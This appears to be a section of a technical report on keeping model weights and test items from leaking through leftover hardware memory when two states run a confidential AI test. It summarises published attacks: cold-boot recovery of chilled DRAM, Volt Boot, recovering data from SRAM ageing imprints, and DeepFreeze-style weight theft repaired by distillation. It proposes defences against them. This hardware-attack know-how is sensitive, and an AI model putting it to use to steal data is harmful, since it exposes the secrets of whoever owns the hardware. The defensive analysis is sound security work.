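Cloud companies face a milder version of the disposal problem every day, because one customer's program follows another's on the same chip. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The chips did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so one program could read what another left there. On one AMD card, the researchers recovered about 181 MB for each query to a language model with 7 billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the model's answer.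 NVIDIA's chips did not have the flaw. Apple fixed the flaw in its newest chips, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory.

FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose circuits the user can rearrange by loading a configuration file. Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues (2024), in *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms*, wrote 4 GB of data to the DRAM on an FPGA board in a public research cloud. They logged out, then logged back in as soon as the system would give the board to a new user, on average 17 minutes and 24 seconds later. Logging out had removed the circuit that refreshes the memory, so the data had been decaying, but 86% of the bits were still correct. Fewer than 1% of the 32-bit words had survived intact, yet a photograph stored in the memory was still recognisable. If several users share a board, the refresh circuit keeps running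 for the others after one logs out, so the next user may be able to read everything that user left in memory.

Some cloud providers clear this memory. Zhang and colleagues note that Amazon's FPGA service does so explicitly, while the standard software for the boards they tested leaves it to the user. They also cite earlier work in which researchers recovered web pages and images from uncleared GPU memory.

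These repairs help less after a confidential test than in a cloud. Linux, for example, clears a block of main memory before giving it to another program, which may be long after the first program has finished. Whoever keeps the hardware can read the memory chips directly, without going through the operating system. The test software should therefore overwrite its own memory before it exits, even if a full wipe comes later.

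### How much fits in a small residue

Engineers who wipe a server cannot reach quite everything, because the wiping program itself has to sit somewhere. samdorey expects this residue to be less than 1 GiB (about 1.07 GB) with a minimal operating system. For a residue of size *R*, the worked example gives

copies of the test set = *R* / 20 MB, and share of the weights = *R* / 1 TB.

One GiB of storage can hold more than 50 copies of the test set but only 0.1% of the weights. Repeating this calculation for each part in the inventory shows which parts should worry each state.

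| Memory | Size | Test material that fits | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-supply controller | 64 KB | 16 items | Less than 0.00001% |
| Management controller's small flash chip | 4 MB | 1,000 items | 0.0004% |
| BIOS chip | 64 MB | 3 full copies | 0.006% |
| Residue of a wipe | 1 GiB | 53 full copies | 0.1% |
| Management controller's main flash | 8 GB | 400 full copies | 0.8% |
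| Drive on a BlueField-3 card | 128 GB | 6,400 full copies | 12.8% |

Compression makes the testing state's position worse. Ordinary text shrinks to perhaps a third of its size, so a 64 MB chip could hold nine or ten copies.

A firmware chip can therefore matter a lot to the testing state but very little to the model state. If we generously assume that each of the 66 firmware entries in NVIDIA's example is a separate 64 MB chip, the chips would hold 4.2 GB in total. If the testing state took the server home with every chip full of model weights, it would have 0.4% of the weights. If the model state kept the server, the chips could hold 211 copies of the test set.

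The XE8545's key-storage chip holds 128 bytes, which is too small for a test item but enough for four of the model state's 32-byte encryption keys. The model state should therefore use keys made only for this test and never use them to encrypt a copy that leaves the building.

### Shortening the list before the test

The states won't have to wipe, check or argue about any part they remove before the test, and drives are the obvious place to start. Removing a B300's ten drives takes away 34.6 TB of flash and leaves no local drive to hold a swap file or crash dump. The test doesn't need local drives, because the example's weights fit in the accelerators' memory. Each state can bring its secret on its own storage server, which the other machines can read but not write to, and keep that server at the end.

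A server without drives has to boot over the network, loading its operating system into main memory each time. The B300 supports this. samdorey did it with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, using a minimal operating system with no display driver, and could then wipe more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory. The inventory then has to include the machine that supplies the operating system, but that machine never needs to receive weights or test items.

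The states should also order servers without a drive controller card and choose simple network cards. BlueField-3 cards can be set to behave like simple ones, but the 128 GB drive stays on the card, and the other side would have to trust the setting.

Firmware chips have to stay, so the aim is to prevent anything from writing to them. Software controls most of the write protection listed in Dell's statement, and many of the smaller chips have no protection. Software-controlled protection does little against a state that controls the software. A physical switch or a permanently wired pin is better because inspectors can see it. The B300 accepts only firmware with a valid digital signature, which makes altered firmware harder to install, but firmware chips often also have areas for settings and logs. If an external programmer can reach a chip, the surest method is to rewrite the whole chip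 after the test with a file that both sides hold, then read it back.

The server cannot easily run without its management controller, but during the test the states can disconnect the controller's network port and turn off its link to the main operating system. On the B300, the controller sits on a replaceable module, so the states could remove and destroy that module after the test and keep the accelerators.

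Logging is harder to give up because engineers need records when something fails. The two sides can switch off swap files, crash dumps and the recording of prompts, and send the remaining log messages to one agreed device with a known capacity. They should keep the key-value cache only in accelerator memory and main memory. If the test crashes, they will have less evidence of the cause and may have to run it again.

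A rehearsal can show whether these settings work. The two states run the same software with a worthless model and harmless questions, each containing a distinctive phrase, and then read every drive and chip they can reach. If a phrase turns up in the management controller, they have found an unplanned copy. They should also search for the key-value entries that the phrases produce, which would not appear as text. The rehearsal will catch accidental copies, but a state that intends to hide data can wait until the real test to do so.

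## Switching off: what can be read from DRAM and accelerator memory

Once the drives are out of the server, almost everything secret is in main memory and HBM. Memory contents take time to fade after the power is cut, so the two states can't treat the machine as empty as soon as they switch it off. At room temperature, the contents last a few seconds in most modern memory modules and minutes in a few. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how long they last in HBM.

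### Why DRAM outlasts its power supply

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which holds a charge, and a transistor, which controls access to it. In some cells a charged capacitor stands for 1, in others for 0. Some charge leaks away even when the transistor is off, so the memory controller typically refreshes each cell every 32 or 64 milliseconds. The cells that lose their data fastest determine this interval. Hassan (2023), in *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation*, notes that most cells hold their data for much longer, and Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, report retention times from milliseconds to many hours.

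Once the refreshing stops, full cells drain and empty cells stay empty. About half the cells are empty to begin with if the data is random, so memory that has lost everything still matches the original in half its bits. A 50% error rate therefore means total loss. Because the decay runs almost entirely in one direction, the share of full cells that have kept their charge, *s*, follows from the error rate *e*:

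*s* = 1 − 2*e*.

At an error rate of 49.5%, 1% of the cells that were charged are still charged, even though the data looks completely lost, and anyone who finds one of these cells knows what it held.

Memory cells leak charge faster when they are hot. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) reports that in tests on 368 low-power memory chips, the number of failing cells rose about tenfold for every 10 °C increase. This rule holds only for refresh intervals below about four seconds, so it can't give a safe waiting time in minutes or hours, but it explains why thieves cool memory to preserve its data. According to Hassan, some cells also switch unpredictably between long and short retention, so a chip that loses its data quickly in a rehearsal may behave somewhat differently in the actual shutdown.

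### What a thief needs

A thief has to restore power before the data fades, read the memory before anything overwrites it, and correct the errors. The data fades only while the power is off, because refreshing resumes as soon as power returns. The thief can then take as long as necessary to copy the data.

*Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that recovering data from memory after the power is cut was practical on ordinary computers. The researchers filled the memory of six machines, built between 1999 and 2007, with a known pattern, cut the power for varying times and counted the bits that had changed. At normal operating temperatures, complete data loss took from about 2.5 seconds to more than a minute, depending on the machine. The newer machines tended to lose data sooner, perhaps because their smaller memory cells held less charge. In the oldest machine,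 traces of a stored picture were still visible after five minutes.

Cooling makes DRAM hold its data much longer after the power is cut. In four machines chilled to about −50 °C, at least 99.9% of the bits survived a minute without power. Another set of modules had about 14,000 wrong bits in a megabyte, less than 0.2%, after an hour in liquid nitrogen. At such temperatures a thief has time to move a module to another computer, where the original machine's start-up software can't clear it.

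Halderman and colleagues were mainly looking for encryption keys, which turned out to be unusually easy to repair. Encryption software also stores values computed from the key, so the memory holds the same information several times over. With 15% of the bits decayed, their program reconstructed about half of the 128-bit keys for AES, a standard cipher, within 30 seconds. Later work on RSA, another widely used system, needed only 27% of the bits. A 32-byte key that unlocks a full copy of the weights can therefore remain recoverable after most other data has decayed, so the model state should overwrite it first.

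### Modern modules

The firmware company 3mdeb ran similar tests at about 18 °C on twelve modules of DDR4 and DDR5, the two most recent generations of ordinary main memory. *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* reports that six of the twelve had lost practically all their data by the time the power came back, even when the operator restored it as fast as possible. Five more lost theirs within about seven seconds. The remaining module, a 4 GB DDR4, had 0.13% of its bits wrong at first, 5.8% after 20 seconds and 47.5% after 80 seconds. An 8 GB module from the same product family lost its data almost at once, so neither brand nor generation reliably predicts how long a module will retain data.

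| Memory | Temperature | Time without power | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC, 1999 | Normal operation | 60 s | 41% |
| Desktop PC, 1999 | −50 °C | 60 s | None found |
| Laptop, 2006 | Normal operation | 40 s | 50% |
| Laptop, 2006 | −50 °C | 40 s | 0.025% |
| 4 GB DDR4 module | 19 °C | 20 s | 5.8% |
| 4 GB DDR4 module | 19 °C | 80 s | 47.5% |
| 4 GB DDR4 module | 19 °C | 120 s | 49.5% |
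| Three desktop DDR5 modules | 18 °C | Under 1 s | 50% |

3mdeb's measurements are limited evidence for a decision between governments. 3mdeb ran each series once, on one unit of each model, without controlling the temperature or cooling any of the memory. It also could not get usable results from ECC memory, the error-correcting kind found in servers, because the start-up software overwrites all of it.

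An immediate reading of 50% also doesn't prove that the data was lost, because many memory controllers scramble data with a pattern that can change at every start. After a restart, the old contents then look random even if every cell has kept its charge. Memory encryption has the same effect, but 3mdeb switched it off for the desktop DDR5 tests. The gradual decay in the 4 GB module is more reliable evidence. It should worry the two states because a server with 2 TB of DRAM contains dozens of modules, and one that decays slowly is enough to preserve a great many test items.

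### What survives in test items

A 4 KB test item has 32,768 bits. At the 4 GB module's initial error rate of 0.13%, about 43 of them are wrong, so roughly one character in a hundred changes and anyone can read the text. At 5.8%, each character has a

(1 − 0.058)⁸ ≈ 62%

chance of surviving intact. A person would struggle with the result. 3mdeb prints a sample sentence with 10% of its bits wrong and judges it unintelligible. But most of the damaged characters differ from the original by a single bit, and the thief knows which way the bits fall, so a language model could probably restore much of the item. After 80 seconds only 5% of the full cells remain, which is too little to rebuild ordinary text from one copy.

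The key-value cache remains readable longer. In the example model, the first layer's entry for one token takes up 4 KB, as much as an entire test item. At an error rate of 49.5%, about 160 of the entry's roughly 16,000 initially full cells are still full. The model state can still use those 160 cells alone to search for the matching token among perhaps 100,000 candidates, because the right token would match nearly all of the cells and a wrong one only about half. A few stray errors would not hide the difference, and Halderman and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of bits flipped in the unexpected direction.

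This rough calculation assumes that the model state can find the cache and reproduce its numbers exactly. It still suggests that the cache may be legible after a wait long enough to destroy the text of the test items, so the two states should overwrite the cache while the machine is running.

### Whether damaged weights are any use

By the same arithmetic, when 5.8% of the bits are wrong, 62% of 8-bit weights survive intact and another 30% have a single wrong bit. The harm from a wrong bit depends on its position. If the weight is a whole number from 0 to 255, an error in the lowest bit changes it by 1 and an error in the highest changes it by 128. With 0.13% of the bits wrong, 99% of the weights survive, but a model with a trillion parameters would still have about ten billion wrong weights.

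Error-correcting memory helps the thief because it typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to repair one error in each group. If 0.13% of bits are wrong, only about 0.4% of groups would contain more errors than the check bits can fix, but if 5.8% are wrong, more than 90% of groups would.

*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes stealing neural networks this way from a Raspberry Pi that passed image-recognition models to a small Intel accelerator. The models were encrypted in storage, but the Pi had to decrypt them into its main memory before use. (The paper calls this memory SRAM, though it is a form of DRAM.) The researchers chilled the memory with a can of air duster and restarted the Pi with their own software, at a cost of less than $10. They recovered 99.96% of the memory's contents at −30 °C, about 99% at −20 °C, and only 62% at −10 °C.

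The attack recovered the network's design in all 100 attempts on each of six small networks. About 0.04% of the recovered weights were wrong, and the stolen copies lost at most 0.5% of the originals' accuracy. Repeating the attack did not remove these errors, because the same memory cells tended to fail each time.

Won and colleagues then simulated worse conditions, in which 1% of the ones turned into zeros and 0.1% of the zeros into ones. Some networks lost 70% of their accuracy. These networks stored weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which one wrong exponent bit can make a weight enormous. The researchers reset all implausible weights to zero, then trained the damaged copy to imitate the original's answers, a method called distillation. This reduced the accuracy loss to less than 10% in most cases and to 13.6% in the worst. Repairing the damaged weights worked much better than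 training from scratch. With a tenth of the original training data, one repaired network was 3.6% less accurate than the original, while the same design trained from scratch was 34% less accurate.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a frontier model, because the largest networks in the study were thousands of times smaller than the one in the worked example. Distillation also requires answers from the original model, and the testing state receives only the agreed result of the test. But if the model state later sells access to the model, the testing state could get those answers and use them to repair damaged weights it had kept. The model state should assume that a copy with 1% of its bits wrong can be repaired. An opponent with a large data centre might also be able to repair a copy with 6% wrong.

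### The missing evidence on HBM

HBM differs from a memory module in ways that mostly favour the defender. A thief can't remove it from its accelerator and read it in another computer. It is also warm when the power is cut. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports an average of 54 °C for idle HBM2, an earlier generation, and a busy accelerator is likely to be hotter.

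The closest measurements come from *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran et al., 2023), in which researchers stopped refreshing six HBM2 chips but left the power on. They held one of the chips at 82 °C. On average, no bits had failed after 35 milliseconds, 0.013% after 1.2 seconds and 0.134% after 10.5 seconds. If a power cut only stopped the refreshing, a hot accelerator would still hold a nearly perfect copy of its share of the weights ten seconds later.

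Cutting the power probably erases DRAM faster than stopping refresh alone. When Yüksel and colleagues left a DDR4 module at 85 °C without refreshing it for 16 seconds, less than 1% of its bits failed, whereas most of 3mdeb's modules lost all their data within seconds of a power cut at a much lower temperature. The products differed, and scrambling may account for some of 3mdeb's results. But a power cut should also speed up data loss, because a powered chip limits leakage by applying a negative voltage beneath its transistors, and that voltage disappears with the power. The figures from Olgun and colleagues therefore probably overstate how long HBM keeps data after a power cut, though nobody has shown by how much.

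Few researchers can test what remains readable in accelerator memory after it is switched off. Large-scale testing of graphics card memory is hard because the memory is soldered in place, according to the website of GPUHammer, a project that caused errors in such memory. HBM is even harder to reach. Kwon, Wen and colleagues (2022) note in *Temperature Estimation of HBM2 Channels with Tail Distribution of Retention Errors* that its direct test port is inaccessible after assembly.

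A thief would therefore normally have to read HBM through the accelerator after a restart, which may destroy the data. Error-correcting memory has to be filled with valid data before use, or the first read produces errors. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* describes a Supermicro server board that blocked this kind of attack by writing a fixed pattern to all of its memory at start-up. Accelerators with error correction presumably do something similar, but this evidence comes from a server's main memory.

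The protection also depends on who controls the firmware. An accelerator that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer will stop most thieves, but a government might persuade a manufacturer on its own territory to sign a version that skips the initialization. Won and colleagues add that a capable attacker may be able to disable such a step by tampering with the hardware. The testing state should worry about this if the model state keeps accelerators designed by one of its own companies.

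The two states could themselves measure how long data remains in accelerator memory after power-off, using the spare accelerators already set aside for inspection. They would load a known pattern, cut the power for different lengths of time and read back what remains. This would require firmware that does not alter the memory at start-up, so they would need the manufacturer's help. The results would give them a waiting time for the model of accelerator they use, including after someone has chilled it.

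### Memory encryption

*MemShield* (Santucci, Ingrassia and colleagues, 2020) calls encryption the principal defence against cold-boot attacks. In the hardware version, a processor creates a random key each time it starts and keeps it in a register on the chip. The memory controller encrypts everything on its way to DRAM and decrypts it on the way back. If the register loses the key when the power is cut, a thief who recovers every bit of the DRAM has only ciphertext. Whether the register loses the key depends on the behaviour of SRAM.

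Intel and AMD both offer memory encryption on server processors, which Intel calls Total Memory Encryption. It covers main memory but not an accelerator's HBM, and it may be off by default. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, has a confidential-computing mode that encrypts data travelling between the processor and the accelerator. As far as is publicly known, the data is then stored unencrypted in HBM, behind access controls. The weights stay in HBM throughout the test, so encrypting main memory would protect many copies of the test items but not the main copy of the weights. For newer accelerators, the two states should ask the manufacturer to state in writing whether each type of memory is encrypted, and check the settings during the rehearsal.

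Scrambling makes electrical signals more regular and the data harder to recognise, but *Dataplant* (2019) notes that researchers have already shown it to be insecure against cold-boot attacks. The same paper describes an industry scheme that clears memory when a computer shuts down, or at the next start if the shutdown was not clean. Clearing at start-up does not protect a module that a thief has moved to a different machine. *CODIC* (2021) proposes memory chips that erase themselves whenever their power returns, which would protect a module even in another machine.

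Even good encryption is hard for both states to trust. The state whose industry built the processor may know of a flaw in how it generates keys, and the other state can't inspect the circuit after the test. The two sides should turn encryption on, since it adds little overhead, but handle the memory as if it were unencrypted.

### The supervised power-down

A keeper who controls a running machine can read the data in its memory without a cold-boot attack. The safest order is therefore to overwrite the memory and then cut the power, with both sides in the room throughout.

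1. **Overwrite while the machine is running.** The test software stops the model and overwrites encryption keys, then the key-value cache and the test items, then the weights. The operators next fill all the HBM and DRAM they can reach with agreed data. An ordinary overwrite convinces only the side that controls the software, so convincing the other side requires a separate proof, and it has to happen before the power goes off.
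2. **Check for parts that react to a power cut.** If the server has a drive controller that saves its cache to flash, the operators empty and disable that cache first. They also make sure that the machine will shut down fully, because a suspended computer keeps refreshing its memory.
3. **Cut all power.** They disconnect every power cable, which also stops the management controller, and any backup battery that supplies memory. Power supplies hold some charge after disconnection, so the clock starts when the last indicator light goes out, as it did in 3mdeb's desktop tests. 3mdeb found no practical difference between an orderly shutdown and a sudden cut in how fast the memory faded.
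4. **Wait with the case closed.** Nobody touches the machine, and no coolant enters the room. The server's own sensors are off, so each side places a simple thermometer against the case and in the air intake and writes down the readings. If the temperature drops below an agreed limit, the wait starts again. A limit of 18 °C would match the conditions of the modern tests.
5. **Sign the record.** It lists the time of the overwrite, the time the power went off, the temperatures and everyone present.

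The only explicit advice on how long to wait after switching off comes from 3mdeb, which recommends two minutes to people worried about leaving a laptop unattended. That is too short here, because 1% of the charged cells in the module that decayed slowest still held their charge after two minutes, and Halderman and colleagues saw traces after five minutes in older memory. A few cells can hold their charge for hours, and there are no measurements for HBM. Until someone tests the actual hardware, 24 hours is a reasonable wait. It is 720 times as long as 3mdeb's advice, and the main expense is a day of guards. The figure is a judgement about margins, and no experiment has established it as a threshold.

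If the power fails during the test, the memory still holds secrets that nobody has overwritten. The worst response is for one side to restart the machine alone, since restoring the power stops the data from decaying. Both sides should leave the machine off, seal it and wait the full period. They can then restart it together, using software they have both approved, and overwrite the memory before doing anything else.

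## Lasting traces in on-chip memory

The 24-hour wait gives the data in DRAM time to fade, but it does not remove imprints, the uneven wear that long-held values leave in the accelerator's SRAM. Someone who later switches the chip on may be able to infer some of those values.

### How a memory cell wears

An SRAM cell typically has six transistors. Four form two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter feeds the other, so the pair keeps one side of the cell at 1 and the other at 0 while the power is on. The remaining two transistors connect the cell to the rest of the chip for reading and writing.

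When the power comes on, both sides of a memory cell start at zero volts and begin to charge, each through its own PMOS transistor. The side whose transistor switches on at the lower voltage usually charges first and sets the cell's value. Designers intend the two sides to be identical, but tiny manufacturing differences make most cells tend to start at one particular value. In *UnTrustZone*, Mahmod and Hicks (2024) switched one microcontroller on repeatedly and found that about 90% of its cells tended strongly toward one value, while the other 10% varied.

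While a memory cell holds a 1, one of its two PMOS transistors is on and the other is off. The one that is on slowly accumulates defects that raise the voltage it needs to switch on, an effect called bias temperature instability. Eventually it may switch on later than the other when the chip is powered up, so a cell that has held a 1 for a long time tends to start at 0. A thief can therefore infer the old data by reading the power-on values and inverting them.

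Hovanes, Zhong and Guin explain in *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022) that some cells reveal more than others about the data they held. A cell that started at 1 when new and starts at 0 now must have held a 1. A cell that started at 0 both times might have held a 1, which strengthens its tendency to start at 0, or it might have held a 0 too briefly to change that tendency. Knowing the chip's original startup values therefore makes it easier to infer the data. Hovanes and colleagues warn that an untrustworthy manufacturer could record these values before delivery. In a confidential test, the state that supplies a cluster could do the same.

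Overwriting changes the voltages in a cell but leaves the transistors as they are. To reverse the wear, the opposite value has to stay in the cell for a long time too. After a test of many hours, a few-second pass of random data makes practically no difference.

### What experiments have recovered

Mahmod and Hicks report that an imprint a thief could use takes decades to form under normal conditions. They sped this up by heating chips to 85 °C and raising the supply voltage to about 2 to 4.5 times its normal level while the secret was still in memory. The method worked on 13 devices from eight manufacturers.

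In one experiment, they left an encryption key in a microcontroller's SRAM for 16 hours under these conditions. They then made the chip erase itself, switched it off and on, and read the power-on values. Across the whole memory, 97.2% of the bits were correct. At that error rate, a 128-bit key would have about four wrong bits, and a computer could try the roughly ten million possible corrections in seconds. They got their best result, 98.3%, by combining readings from three chips that had held the same program and comparing each chip's power-on values with those recorded when it was new.

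Tisha, Odom and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Secrets*, needed no record of the original state. They stored an image in two memory chips, aged the chips with heat, and divided them into 32 segments that all held the same data. After recording 20 power-ups, they kept the chips at 100 °C for 12 hours, alternating every two hours between all ones and all zeros. This aged the less worn transistor in each cell until it roughly matched the other, which restored the cell's original power-up tendency. They then recorded another 20 power-ups and compared the two sets.

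| Memory | Ageing while the secret was present | Copies used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller holding a key | 4.8 V instead of 1.2 V, 85 °C, 16 hours | 1 | 97.2% of bits correct |
| Microcontroller holding a program | 5.5 V, 85 °C, 24 hours | 1 | About 88% correct |
| Same | Same | 3 | 95.8% correct |
| Raspberry Pi 3 cache | 2.2 V instead of 1.2 V, 85 °C, 120 hours | 1 | 79.2% correct |
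| Raspberry Pi 4 cache | 1.62 V instead of 0.8 V, 120 hours | 1 | About 93% correct |
| Separate memory chips | 100 °C | 1 | 20.98% of the image recovered |
| Same | Same | 4 | 56.29% recovered |
| Same | Same | 32 | 99.08% recovered |

The first five results come from Mahmod and Hicks and the last three from Tisha and colleagues. The two sets use different measures. Random guessing would get 50% of bits correct, whereas the 20.98% counts only the bits the researchers could identify. If they had guessed the rest at random, about 60% of all bits would have been correct.

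Extra copies help because the random manufacturing differences hide different bits in each one. If every copy independently reveals 21% of the data, *n* copies together reveal

1 − 0.79ⁿ.

This gives 61% for four copies and more than 99.9% for 32, fairly close to the measured results. Eight copies, one for each accelerator in a typical server, would reveal about 85%.

Waiting for the imprint to disappear could take months. In his master's thesis, *Aging-Induced Data Imprinting in SRAM Arrays*, Stephen Vellankanni (2026) reports that imprints on several manufacturers' chips can remain visible that long at room temperature.

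The attack in *UnTrustZone* is a poor guide to a confidential test because its voltages stop the processor from running, so nobody could apply them while the AI model was answering questions. Once the operators have overwritten the memory, whoever keeps the hardware has no secret left to burn in. *UnTrustZone* also reports that a chip's power-on values hardly changed after up to 16 hours at 85 °C and normal voltage. Hovanes and colleagues, however, recovered part of an image after four hours of ageing at 85 °C, so chips differ. The greatest danger is that someone seizes a machine before the operators overwrite its memory.

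### Volt Boot

Someone who seizes a running machine can also use a faster attack that does not depend on ageing, which Mahmod and Hicks (2022) call Volt Boot in *SRAM Has No Chill*. Modern processors have separate power supply lines for different parts of the chip. The attacker connects an outside power supply to the line that feeds the SRAM, sets it to the normal voltage, and then disconnects the machine's main supply. Everything else shuts down while the SRAM keeps its data, and the attacker restarts the machine with software that copies the data out. On two Raspberry Pi models, the researchers recovered the contents of the processor's innermost caches without error.

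Volt Boot fails if the voltage drops too low even briefly, because the cells lose their data and return to their preferred values when power is restored. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues (2024), in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, found that a microcontroller's SRAM lost all its data within 45 milliseconds at room temperature but kept nearly all of it for 600 milliseconds at −25 °C. Among separate memory chips, those made with newer manufacturing processes lost data sooner. Volt Boot's inventors cut the power to a Raspberry Pi 4 for a few milliseconds at −40 °C and found no data left in its cache.

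The supervised power-down therefore defeats Volt Boot, if both sides can see that nothing else is powering the chip. The main worry is a hidden battery. The Raspberry Pi 4 needed only 8 milliamps at 0.8 volts to keep its SRAM alive, and an ordinary coin cell could supply that for about four days, much longer than the 24-hour wait. An accelerator would need a much bigger battery, which is harder to hide. Inspectors should look for one before the test. When the power goes off, the operators can also use a voltmeter to confirm that the voltage at the accelerator's supply points is zero, without reading any data.

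### How far this applies to AI accelerators

The weights of a large model sit in HBM, and small pieces of them pass through the accelerator's SRAM as it works. Hanif and Shafique (2021) modelled the wear this causes in *DNN-Life*. If the weights pass through in *K* blocks, each SRAM cell cycles through the same *K* bits. With 20 blocks of random bits, more than a tenth of the cells hold one value at least 70% of the time.

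In the worked example, each accelerator holds 125 GB of weights. If they pass through a 50 MB cache, *K* is 2,500. For random bits, the share of time that a cell holds a 1 then has a standard deviation of

0.5 / √2,500 = 1 percentage point.

About 95% of cells would hold a 1 between 48% and 52% of the time, so both transistors would wear almost equally. Even a perfect measurement of a cell would give only the average of 2,500 unrelated bits. Real caches are less regular, which should blur the traces further. Test items spend even less time in any one cell, so imprinting in caches is unlikely to expose the weights or the test items.

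Encryption keys are a more serious problem because a key may stay in the same register from start-up to shutdown. Suppose a register ages like the chips that Tisha and colleagues tested. Examining one accelerator would then leave about 202 of a 32-byte key's 256 bits unknown, far too many to guess. If all eight accelerators held the same key in the same place, examining all of them would leave only about 39 bits unknown, and a modern computer could try every possibility within hours. The model state should therefore give each accelerator its own key.

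Program code is another exception. An accelerator has many identical processing blocks, and each keeps a copy of the instructions it is running. Code that stays in the same place for most of the test could leave hundreds of matching imprints across eight accelerators. The software that runs the model may therefore be more exposed than the weights.

Some accelerators are built around SRAM and can keep weights there for the whole test. Hanif and Shafique mention wafer-scale chips with up to 18 GB of on-chip memory. If a thief recovered 21% of the bits and guessed the rest, only about 2% of 8-bit weights would be entirely correct, far too few to repair the model. But states that run several copies of the model in parallel to save time would give the thief several imprints of every weight. They should avoid such accelerators or plan from the start to destroy them.

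Nobody appears to have published a test of imprinting on a data-centre GPU or other AI accelerator. The closest evidence comes from the FPGA boards in Amazon's cloud, which Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) studied in *Pentimento*. The researchers held random values on 64 of a chip's internal wires for 200 hours, then took the role of the next customer and measured the speed of signals along the same wires for 25 hours. Signal timing differed between wires that had held a 1 and those that had held a 0, by at most about two trillionths of a second on cloud boards, and wiping the board between customers does not prevent this.

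These imprints were in wires, though, and the attack requires knowing which wires carried the secret. Drewes and colleagues considered imprints in the FPGA's SRAM too faint for the sensors a cloud customer can use. They describe an earlier experiment in which Zick and colleagues detected such imprints after 922 hours of use at high temperature. That experiment needed a very precise external clock, which a keeper with a laboratory could easily attach.

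A thief would also have to read the accelerator's SRAM before anything overwrites it. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, could do this on an old Nvidia graphics card. When they overwrote the memory and reset the card, nearly the same power-on values returned, so data stored only briefly left no visible trace. They could not read the SRAM this way on a newer Nvidia card or on the cards they tried from ATI, another manufacturer. As with HBM, a government might gain access with help from a manufacturer on its territory.

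Mahmod and Hicks expect server processors to be vulnerable, partly because smaller transistors age more easily, but they did not test any. The two states could measure the effect on the spare accelerators. They would hold a known pattern in SRAM for as long as the real test will last, at the same temperature and voltage, and then read the power-on values with the manufacturer's help.

### Countermeasures and their costs

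The simplest protection during the test is to avoid leaving secrets unchanged in memory for long. Drewes and colleagues suggest changing keys regularly or inverting stored data, for example every hour. This takes little computing time but makes the software more complicated, and a mistake could interrupt the test.

Inverting weights takes more care. If a program inverts every second block it writes and the number of blocks is even, each block is written in the same form on every pass, and the wear stays uneven. Inverting all the blocks on every second pass avoids this. Hanif and Shafique propose circuits that balance the wear automatically, but these must be built into the chip. Manufacturers have their own reason to add such features, which can make hardware last longer. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of the field, cites a design that nearly doubles a cache's lifespan by swapping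 its stored values.

Shortening the test gives only limited protection because ageing is fastest at the beginning. In one of the accelerated experiments, Mahmod and Hicks recovered 88% of bits after two hours and 96% after 16. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that lower voltages and temperatures slow the process. The two states should fix the accelerators' voltage before the test and record it throughout. Good cooling during the test also helps, but it has to stop before the power-down, when cold would preserve the contents of DRAM.

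After the test, ageing the memory with balanced patterns can remove much of an imprint. The 12-hour treatment that Tisha and colleagues used to read old data also erased that data's traces from the cells. This protects the secret only if nobody has recorded the memory's power-on values between the test and the treatment, because the attack works by comparing the values before and after the treatment. Both sides therefore have to watch the chip from power-off until the treatment ends. The treatment also wears out the chip and requires software that can hold a pattern in every cell, which an accelerator's caches may not allow.

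Writing the opposite of the old data is more direct, but the software then needs access to the secret. It can also be slow. On a new FPGA board, Drewes and colleagues found that wires that had held a 1 for 200 hours recovered in 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200.

Radiation works on the whole chip at once, including cells that software cannot reach. Stephen Vellankanni removed nearly all traces from most of his aged chips with an absorbed dose of 50 to 100 krad(Si). That is at least a hundred times the dose that would kill a person, so the accelerators would have to go to a shielded facility under joint guard. They might not work reliably afterwards, and a treatment that succeeds on most chips gives weak assurance to a state with an important secret. The memory also has to be cleared of secrets before the treatment. *Analysis of SRAM PUF Integrity Under Ionizing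 Radiation* (Surendranathan, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that data present during irradiation affects later power-on values.

Destroying the die removes the imprint without any of these uncertainties, but the accelerator is lost. For an ordinary GPU that ran a test for a few days at normal voltages, with temporary keys specific to that test, the risk of imprinting alone is too small to justify destruction. Destruction is easier to justify for an SRAM-based accelerator that held the same weights for weeks.

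## Erasing storage drives and destroying encryption keys

A solid-state drive keeps its data for years without power, so the 24-hour wait that lets DRAM fade does not clear it. Taking the drives out of the test server removes most of the flash. But the storage servers that supply the weights and test items still have drives, as does the equipment that records the test, and some of these drives are in a rival's building. The two states can try to erase the drives, or they can store only encrypted data on them and destroy the keys. The owner of each secret can destroy its keys without the other state's help.

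### Why overwriting a flash drive leaves data behind

A flash chip stores data in pages of a few kilobytes, grouped into blocks of typically 64 to 256 pages. Writing to a page can only turn ones into zeros, and the chip must erase the whole block to turn them back. So when data changes, the drive's controller writes the new version to a different page and updates the table that translates the computer's addresses into physical locations. The old page keeps its contents until the controller erases its block.

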